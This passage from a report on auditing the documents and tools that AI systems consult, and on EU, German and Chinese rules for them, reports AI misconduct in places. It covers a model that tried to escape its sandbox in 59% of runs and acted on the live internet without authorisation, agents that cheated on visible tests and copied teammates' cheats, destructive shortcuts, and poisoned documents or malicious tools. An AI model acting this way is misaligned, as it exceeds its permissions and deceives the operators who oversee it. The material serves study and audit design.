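Finding a false source can also lead investigators to stop too early. In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless. If the company had fixed the network and stopped there, it would have learned much less about Mythos 5.

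Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests by AISI. The testers had deliberately given it access, so checking whether the network was isolated wouldn't have revealed a mistake.

These conditions were unusual because the models were told to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But in simulated programming tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its isolated environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

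### Auditing the parts together

Some researchers argue for auditing the whole system instead of choosing between the model and its sources. They borrow the idea from safety engineering. Davis and colleagues cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's changes to the control software had not received adequate review, and pilots lacked training for the errors it could cause. Aviation auditors therefore have to test the whole system for faults.

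*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger and colleagues, extends this reasoning to the people around an AI system. It proposes three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, an evaluator would first measure how often the system produces false statements, then whether users believe them, and finally whether public trust in shared information suffers. They call tests of capability "critical, but insufficient", and the same applies to a source audit. If the shop's page is wrong but the chatbot links clearly to the terms of sale, some customers will notice the error before they act on it.

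Mökander and colleagues explain in more detail how their audits of developers, models and applications should fit together. The application auditor uses the report on a model's known weaknesses to decide what to test. Records of failures in applications go back to the developer, and the developer's auditor checks whether anyone acts on them. A published finding that a model seldom declines to answer would be a reason to test the shop's chatbot with questions about products the shop doesn't sell.

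They also explain why the model audit can't replace the audit of the application. What counts as unfair discrimination, for example, depends on the use and on local law, so an auditor can say little about it before knowing where and how the model will be used. The model audit is still necessary because developers can document general weaknesses that will affect many future uses of their models, even if they don't know all of those uses.

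New evidence on groups of agents supports auditing a model and its sources together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

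The shared record is a context source, but the tendency to copy a cheat is a property of the model. A test of one agent working alone would have greatly underestimated the problem. Cleaning the record afterward wouldn't have solved it, because on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An auditor would have to run several agents together and check what they write before other agents read it.

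The main difficulty with system audits is the number of combinations. A company with 4 candidate models, 5 sets of instructions and 10 collections of documents has 200 possible systems, and changing a tool creates more. Each result applies only to the combination the auditor tested. Mökander and colleagues would require audits of developers and models but recommend using application audits more selectively.

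System audits can also miss the interactions they are supposed to find. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* notes that audits of applications often concentrate on final outputs and treat the model as a black box. The auditing methods are also less mature than the arguments for them. Of the 58 documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, 65.5% proposed or described an approach without applying an existing one. Their search ended in 2024, so practice may have improved since.

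### Where the next hour should go

The accuracy formula can help an operator decide whether to work on the sources or the model. Raising *r*, the share of questions for which the system supplies the right passage, by one point adds *a*₁ − *a*₀ points to overall accuracy. Raising *a*₁, the model's accuracy when it has that passage, by one point adds *r* points. Suppose that an hour of source work raises *r* by Δ*r* and an hour of model work raises *a*₁ by Δ*a*₁. The source work adds more if

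Δ*r* · (*a*₁ − *a*₀) > Δ*a*₁ · *r*

The hour spent auditing sources has to include time for repairs, since finding errors doesn't fix them. For most operators, working on the model means comparing models, rewriting the instructions and switching if another model does better.

This example uses invented figures to compare a hospital service that answers nurses' questions from the hospital's own protocols with a general coding agent that works on a company's software. For the coding agent, *r* is the share of tasks for which it has the files and documentation it needs, and accuracy is the share of tasks it completes correctly.

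| | Hospital service | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has the needed text (*r*) | 75% | 95% |
| Correct with the text (*a*₁) | 92% | 70% |
| Correct without it (*a*₀) | 25% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 75.3% | 69.3% |
| Gain from one more point of *r* | 0.67 points | 0.15 points |
| Gain from one more point of *a*₁ | 0.75 points | 0.95 points |
| Largest possible gain from raising *r* | 16.8 points | 0.8 points |
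| Largest possible gain from raising *a*₁ | 6.0 points | 28.5 points |

At the hospital, raising *r* by a point improves accuracy slightly less than raising *a*₁ by a point, but *r* has much more room to improve. The missing protocols are probably also easier to find than a model that makes half as many mistakes. If 40 hours of work on the corpus raised *r* by five points, accuracy would rise by 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 points if the same time spent comparing models raised *a*₁ by two points.

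Replacing outdated protocols should take priority over adding missing ones. If the model answers only 10% of questions correctly when it receives an outdated protocol, replacing that protocol with the current one raises accuracy to 92%. Adding a missing protocol raises it from 25% to 92%. The difference in harm is probably even larger, because a nurse who gets no answer can ask a colleague, while one who gets an outdated dose may give it to a patient.

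The best use of the hospital's time changes as the corpus improves. Once *r* reaches 95%, perfect retrieval could add only 3.4 points, while a perfect model could add 7.6. The model's quality matters more when the sources are good, because the model then has the right text for more questions. A hospital that has spent two years cleaning its protocols may therefore need to work on the model next.

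For the coding agent, source work would have to raise *r* by more than six points to match a one-point gain in *a*₁, but *r* can rise by only five. The model is already competent in common programming languages and can often succeed without a particular document. Comparing models on the company's own tasks is much more promising. An agent that works on an unusual programming language or a poorly documented internal system could have a much lower *a*₀, and its figures would look more like the hospital's.

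Accuracy also counts every failure equally, so it is a poor measure for an agent that can delete files. Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks a week, an ordinary mistake takes an hour to fix, and a destructive shortcut takes 100 hours. A change that prevents 50 ordinary mistakes a week saves 50 hours. Switching to a model that takes a destructive shortcut once in 2,000 tasks instead of once in 200 saves 450 hours a week, even if the new model is no more accurate. Results like Gray Swan's are therefore worth reading before the company chooses a model, although they can't show how often a model would take such shortcuts on the company's own tasks.

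The coding agent's sources also need an audit for reasons outside the formula. A malicious skill or an altered tool description can do great harm while *r* stays at 95%. The company should therefore limit what each tool can do and check new skills, even though adding documents would hardly improve the agent's work.

With 100 hours each, the hospital might spend 60 on its protocols and 30 on testing the complete service, including questions it should decline to answer. The remaining 10 would be enough to read published model audits and run a short comparison. The software company might spend 20 hours on tools, skills and instruction files, 35 on comparing models, and 45 on rehearsals in an isolated copy of its systems, with every command and network connection recorded. These divisions are judgments based on invented figures. Either organization could replace the figures with its own by grading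 a few hundred logged questions or tasks and noting whether the system had the text it needed and whether the result was right in each case.

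## What regulators require of context sources and what they could require

The hospital and the software company could divide their 100 hours as they liked because nobody required them to check any particular part of their systems. Regulators could make some of those checks compulsory. Most AI rules concern how developers train and test models, but a few also cover the documents a system consults.

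### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, education, credit checks and law enforcement. A chatbot that answers refund questions isn't high-risk. In *AI Act Chatbot*, the Austrian regulator RTR classified its own RAG system as limited-risk and concluded that it must tell users they are dealing with an AI, label the answers as AI-generated and make sure its staff know enough about AI. None of these duties concerns whether the documents behind the answers are true or current.

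The shop would have more to do if it used AI to hire staff. Suppose it builds a system that uses a rented language model to compare applications with a corpus of job descriptions and hiring rules. One old job description still asks for a university degree, a requirement the shop dropped two years ago, and the system ranks good applicants low because of it.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this kind of system with a bank's software and compliance teams. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must show that the finished system complies with the Act, but it may struggle to do so because it depends on the model's developer for technical information. The shop doesn't have this problem with its job descriptions because it can read them at any time.

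The shop also has time to prepare. The duties for recruitment systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*; European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

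### Is a corpus covered by the rules on data?

Article 10 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, sets the rules on data quality (European Commission, *Article 10*, online edition of the Act). Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, must also consider where the data came from, examine them for bias and identify gaps. If these rules covered the shop's corpus, someone would have to look for the outdated job description.

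The EU AI Act's definitions suggest that Article 10's rules on training, validation and testing data don't cover the documents a system retrieves. The European Commission's *Article 3* entry defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and retrieving a document such as a job description doesn't change those parameters. Validation data help developers tune a trained system, and testing data are used for an independent evaluation before release. The Act has a separate term, "input data", for data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on. That describes a retrieved passage almost exactly, but Article 10 doesn't mention input data. When legislators amended Article 10 in 2026, they deleted a paragraph on sensitive personal data but left the three kinds of data as they were.

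Supporters of a wider reading can cite the Commission's summary of Article 10, in which the requirements "apply to all datasets used in high-risk AI systems". The Commission notes that its summaries aren't legally binding. This one probably refers to the article's last paragraph, which covers systems developed without training a model. For those systems, the rules apply only to testing data.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) treats the corpus a system consults as part of its "effective training data", because the corpus can change daily and affects the answers much as training data would. Paul and Nandy argue that a company need not document the text someone else used to train the model, but must document the corpus it controls. This makes good sense as policy, but it is harder to defend as a reading of the law, whose definition of training data mentions learnable parameters.

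The argument from testing data seems stronger. Before release, the shop must test its hiring system with sample applications and the corpus the system will search. The copy of the corpus used in that test is arguably testing data, so it should be as free of errors as possible. On this reading, the shop would have had to remove the old job description before the test, but Article 10 would not cover a false document added a month later.

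For everything except that copy, the narrow reading fits the text better. The shop still couldn't ignore its corpus, because other articles require continuous risk management and an appropriate level of accuracy for the whole system. If outdated job descriptions make the rankings unreliable, the shop has a compliance problem regardless of what Article 10 covers.

Technical standards may lead companies to check their corpora anyway. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18284, on the quality of datasets in AI. The German standards institute, DIN, says in its project description, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the project considers "any data", including training, validation and test data. Davenport's outline of the June 2025 draft, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, has sections on poisoned data and on maintaining and retiring datasets. A company could apply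 all of this to its corpus, but a standard can't extend the law it supports.

### Input data, documentation and logs

Other articles of the Act come closer to the corpus. The table shows what they require and where they stop.

| Provision | Main requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Documentation of training data, third-party tools, input data and changes to the system | Whether to list the consulted documents |
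| Article 12 | Automatic logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring | Whether to log the retrieved passages |
| Article 26(4) | Relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where the deployer controls them | Whether the data are true and current |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers keep the logs for at least six months | What the system logs in the first place |

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* entry requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and representative "to the extent" that they control the data. If retrieved passages count as input data, this duty covers the job descriptions. However, an outdated description of the right job may still meet that standard, so the shop could comply with the wording of Article 26(4) and still rank applicants by the wrong rules.

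Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), goes further in its guide to Article 10. It advises deployers who control input data to take the same measures as providers, which would include looking for errors and gaps. The guide isn't binding. It predates the 2026 amendment, which didn't change the passages this advice depends on.

Calling a corpus input data also has a weakness. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs of systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, to record the reference database against which the system checked the input data. Here the photograph is the input and the database is separate, so one could argue that an application is input data and the corpus is not. But a RAG system puts the retrieved passages into the prompt together with the application, and the model bases its output on both.

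The duties also leave a gap when a vendor supplies both the system and the corpus. Article 26(4) doesn't apply to the shop using the system, because the shop doesn't control the documents. The vendor's duties under Article 10 concern training, validation and testing data. The vendor still has general duties on risk and accuracy, but neither company has an explicit duty to keep the documents current.

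The documentation rules do more to help an auditor than to require an audit. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* entry, the provider's file must describe the system's architecture, the third-party tools it uses, specifications of input data "as appropriate" and relevant changes to the system over its lifetime. A careful provider would describe the corpus under several of these headings, but a less careful one might write only that the system searches "internal documents".

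In an example from Paul and Nandy, a company runs a high-risk chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after the chatbot's first assessment, the company rebuilds the search index with updated documents, and the share of answers with made-up content rises from 4% to 9%. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the company doesn't treat the new index as one because the model is the same.

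The definition of "substantial modification" makes the problem worse because it covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider can therefore state at the start that it will update the documents every week, and none of those updates will count as substantial modifications. Annex IV does require the provider to describe such planned changes and how it will keep the system compliant. A regulator could use that requirement to ask for regular checks of the corpus.

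### What the German authorities expect

Germany's data protection authorities address the corpus directly in their October 2025 guidance. Because the guidance applies the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which is already in force, the guidance doesn't depend on the dates in the AI Act or on whether a system is high-risk.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The Datenschutzkonferenz concludes that an organization running a RAG system must regularly check whether its reference documents are sound, current and complete. It doesn't specify how often to check, how many documents to read or what error rate is acceptable. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the GDPR also requires organizations to be able to demonstrate compliance. An operator who has checked the documents but kept no record would find that difficult.

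The guidance covers many of the steps in a corpus audit:

- Operators should not use documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources.
- They should remove page numbers, headers and footers before cutting documents into chunks.
- They should choose an embedding model that suits the language of the documents, and delete or anonymize personal data that the system doesn't need.
- They have to give users access only to the documents their role requires, and take poisoning attacks into account.

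Web search regularly fails to meet the authorities' requirements for outside sources. The authorities don't ban it outright, but they suggest that a system may need to rank internal sources above external ones. Their advice is fairly clearly against letting the hiring system search the web for an applicant's name, because it could attribute a stranger's criminal record to her.

The authorities accept that RAG can reduce some of the risks that result from training a model unlawfully and may count as one of several safeguards, but RAG doesn't make such a model lawful. They also warn that a model may combine personal data from the documents with personal data from its training. For example, it could connect a name on an application with a news story from its training data and lower the applicant's score without mentioning the story. A source audit wouldn't detect this because the story isn't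 in the corpus. The authorities therefore want the legal assessment to cover the components and how they work together.

The guidance covers only personal data, so it applies to job applications and staff records but not to a refund page that names nobody. Many of the false documents described so far would cause harm without involving personal data. The guidance also leaves out systems that get information through ordinary database lookups or requests to other software, as many tools do.

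### A 5% limit in China

China has a much more precise rule, but it covers training data. GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) took effect on November 1, 2025, and applies to generative AI services for the public. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a data supplier, a company has to examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it has to sample each source again and may not train on any that exceeds the limit.

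The standard also explains how assessors can check the company's work. They review at least 10% of the company's records of these source checks. For each type of data, such as text or images, they have people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, 96% of which must be acceptable. A sample that large has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. For data the company collected itself, assessors pick at least 1,000 items and look for records of when and where the company obtained them.

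None of this explicitly covers a corpus the model consults, because the standard defines training data as data that serve directly as input for model training. A Chinese company could apparently reject a website as training data and still let its chatbot search it. Two other provisions would limit the damage by requiring the company to monitor the model's inputs for attacks such as injected instructions, and requiring at least 90% of the model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks.

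A rule extending sampling to consulted documents would be easy to write, but it would miss most of the failures that matter to the shop. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 categories, from incitement against the state to discrimination and violations of privacy. One of them is "false and harmful information", but an outdated refund period would hardly qualify. A percentage limit can't stop a targeted attack either. The five texts planted in PoisonedRAG made up about 0.0002% of the corpus, which would have passed easily.

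The Chinese rule is still useful as a model for audits. It sets a sample size, a limit and a consequence, and it requires assessors to examine the data as well as the company's paperwork. The German guidance covers the right documents but doesn't set a sample size or a limit.

### Brokers, banks and clinics

Financial supervisors mostly apply general rules on records and risk to AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggested in its 2026 oversight report that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. An auditor could use these records to trace an answer to its sources only if the stored prompts include the retrieved passages. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses and manage data quality throughout each system's life. From the inventory, a supervisor could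 learn that a bank has a RAG system, but not necessarily what is in its corpus.

US health rules on decision support cover individual sources in more detail. A rule that the health department finalized in December 2023 required certified health-record software to let clinicians see where evidence-based recommendations came from, including the citation, developer, funding source, and dates of release and revision. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

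Both rules rely on the clinician to notice a problem. A revision date of 2019 might well make a nurse suspicious of a protocol, but a busy nurse may not look at the date. Neither rule requires anyone to search the rest of the collection for other outdated protocols. The disclosures also have limited political support, since the department proposed in December 2025 to abolish the "model card" requirements that the 2023 rule introduced for AI.

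Laws on the most powerful models have less to do with a company's documents. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared regimes that apply once a developer uses a certain amount of computing power for training, and found that none attaches a duty to later use of the model. The three main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 also focus on models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all of them would set up evaluations of frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could matter when a planted document misleads an agent, but the developer held liable may never have seen the document.

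### A possible rule

A rule for context sources could cover the documents themselves, as the German authorities do, and set numbers, as the Chinese standard does. It would apply to systems whose errors can seriously harm people, such as ones that rank job applicants or advise nurses, but not to refund chatbots. Each duty would fall on whoever can change the source, which would close the gap between vendors and deployers. The table describes seven duties, with invented findings from the shop's hiring system.

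| Duty | What the operator has to do | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Source inventory | List every document collection, tool and memory store, with an owner | Nobody is responsible for the old job descriptions |
| Change log | Record what changed, when, and who approved it | Someone added a language requirement without approval |
| Sampled error rate | Check a random sample against reliable outside records | 6% of the job requirements in use are outdated |
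| Retrieval log | Record the passages and versions behind each output | An applicant ranked low because of the old degree rule |
| Planted-document tests | Use marked test documents to check updates, deletions and access | A withdrawn requirement stays searchable for three days |
| Auditor access | Let an outside auditor search the corpus and choose the sample | The inventory leaves out a shared folder |
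| Re-audit triggers | Repeat the audit after specified changes | A new embedding model no longer finds the current rules |

The retrieval log has to be made when the search runs, because repeating the search later may not show what the system read. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 50 queries to an unchanged collection of 1,060 documents. A typical vector search returned different sets of documents for 80% of the queries, and the average overlap between sets was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary keyword search returned the same documents every time. The collection was artificial and Sulpovar's company sells related software, but others can easily repeat the test because it only requires comparing lists of documents.

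EU legislators could add this duty with a small change to Article 12, which already requires remote biometric identification systems to log the database they consulted. They could extend that requirement to every high-risk system that searches a corpus and add the retrieved passages and their versions to what must be logged. Auditors would then have most of what they need to trace an answer.

The triggers for a new audit need more thought because a corpus may change every day. Paul and Nandy's software compares hashes of the corpus with those from the last assessment and grades each change in the system by severity. The mildest changes lead to an automatic retest within four hours. More serious ones also lead to a human review within 48 hours, and the most serious lead to a complete reassessment. A legal rule could be simpler and require a new sample once 10% of the documents have changed.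 If a random 2% changed each week, a new sample would be due about every six weeks. A new embedding model, a new way of splitting documents or a new outside source would trigger an audit immediately, since each can change many answers at once.

For the open web, the rule could require regular samples of real questions and saved copies of the pages the system read, instead of the inventory and the change log. Operators that find even this too expensive can restrict the system to sources they can check.

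### Cost, secrecy and the risk of paperwork

Paying reviewers to read documents is probably the largest regular cost. At five minutes per document, a sample of 400 takes about 33 hours, or 133 hours a year if the operator repeats the review every quarter. A large employer can afford this for a system that ranks thousands of applicants. A small firm may have only 200 relevant documents and could read them all in about 17 hours. These estimates leave out the time needed to correct documents, and a reviewer who has to ask another department about each one will need much longer.

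Software can do part of the work. Paul and Nandy turned the Act's requirements into 43 automatic checks and tested them on two company systems. The checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, including three violations that could lead to fines, and reduced audit labor by about 75%. Two systems are too few to predict savings elsewhere, and the researchers tested their own software. Their checks also cover the whole system, so the labor saved on reading documents could be quite different. A program can easily confirm that a job description has an owner and a date, but someone who knows the job has to decide whether it still requires a degree.

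Companies will object that a corpus contains trade secrets. An auditor can work on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the sample size, the error rate and the date. The company could also publish a single hash of the whole document list, so that it could later prove which version the auditor had seen without revealing the contents. Publishing a hash for each document would be riskier, because a competitor who guessed the exact wording of a short price list could confirm the guess by computing its hash.

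This objection is weaker for sources than for models. Punzi and colleagues describe developers' secrecy as one reason companies can't get the information they need about the models they build on. The operator of a hiring system already has its own documents and can show them to an auditor without anyone else's permission. For documents licensed from a publisher or tools that run on another company's computers, the operator would need contracts that allow an audit.

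Privacy is harder to protect, because the hiring system's retrieval logs might contain whole applications. Data protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict, so an operator can't justify keeping everything by citing the Act. As a compromise, the operator could log document numbers and versions instead of full text, and store the applications separately under stricter access rules. Once the shop erases an application, nobody can reproduce that ranking exactly, but the log still shows whether the system used the old degree rule.

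The most serious objection is that companies would produce the records without improving the sources. Some automatic checks make this easy. One of Paul and Nandy's criteria tests only whether the model developer's summary of its training data exists in a machine-readable form, so a useless summary would pass. Approval records have a similar weakness. Sulpovar and colleagues' software can prove that an authorized person approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. But if that person approved the wrong degree requirement, the ranking will be wrong even though the approval record is valid.

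An error rate can also be misleading. Suppose 60 of the shop's 1,000 documents are outdated, which is 6%. If the shop adds 5,000 correct but irrelevant documents, such as old canteen menus, the rate falls to 1% even though the hiring system is no better. The rule should therefore require the auditor to sample documents in proportion to how often the system retrieves them, so that the menus would almost never appear in the sample. Rarely used documents that could do great harm, such as the rules for applicants with disabilities, need a separate check.

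A single error limit for all systems would be a poor safeguard, because getting 5% of doses wrong in a hospital is far worse than getting 5% of room numbers wrong. Paul and Nandy propose that companies declare their limits in advance and justify them. A company could then declare a limit so high that its system always passes, and the regulator would need the power to reject that limit.

An outside auditor can discourage empty paperwork by testing the company's reviewers with planted errors too. If the reviewers find 8 of 20, a reported error rate of 2% probably means a true rate of about 5%. With only 20 planted errors this correction is rough, but the test would expose a company whose reviewers sign documents without reading them.
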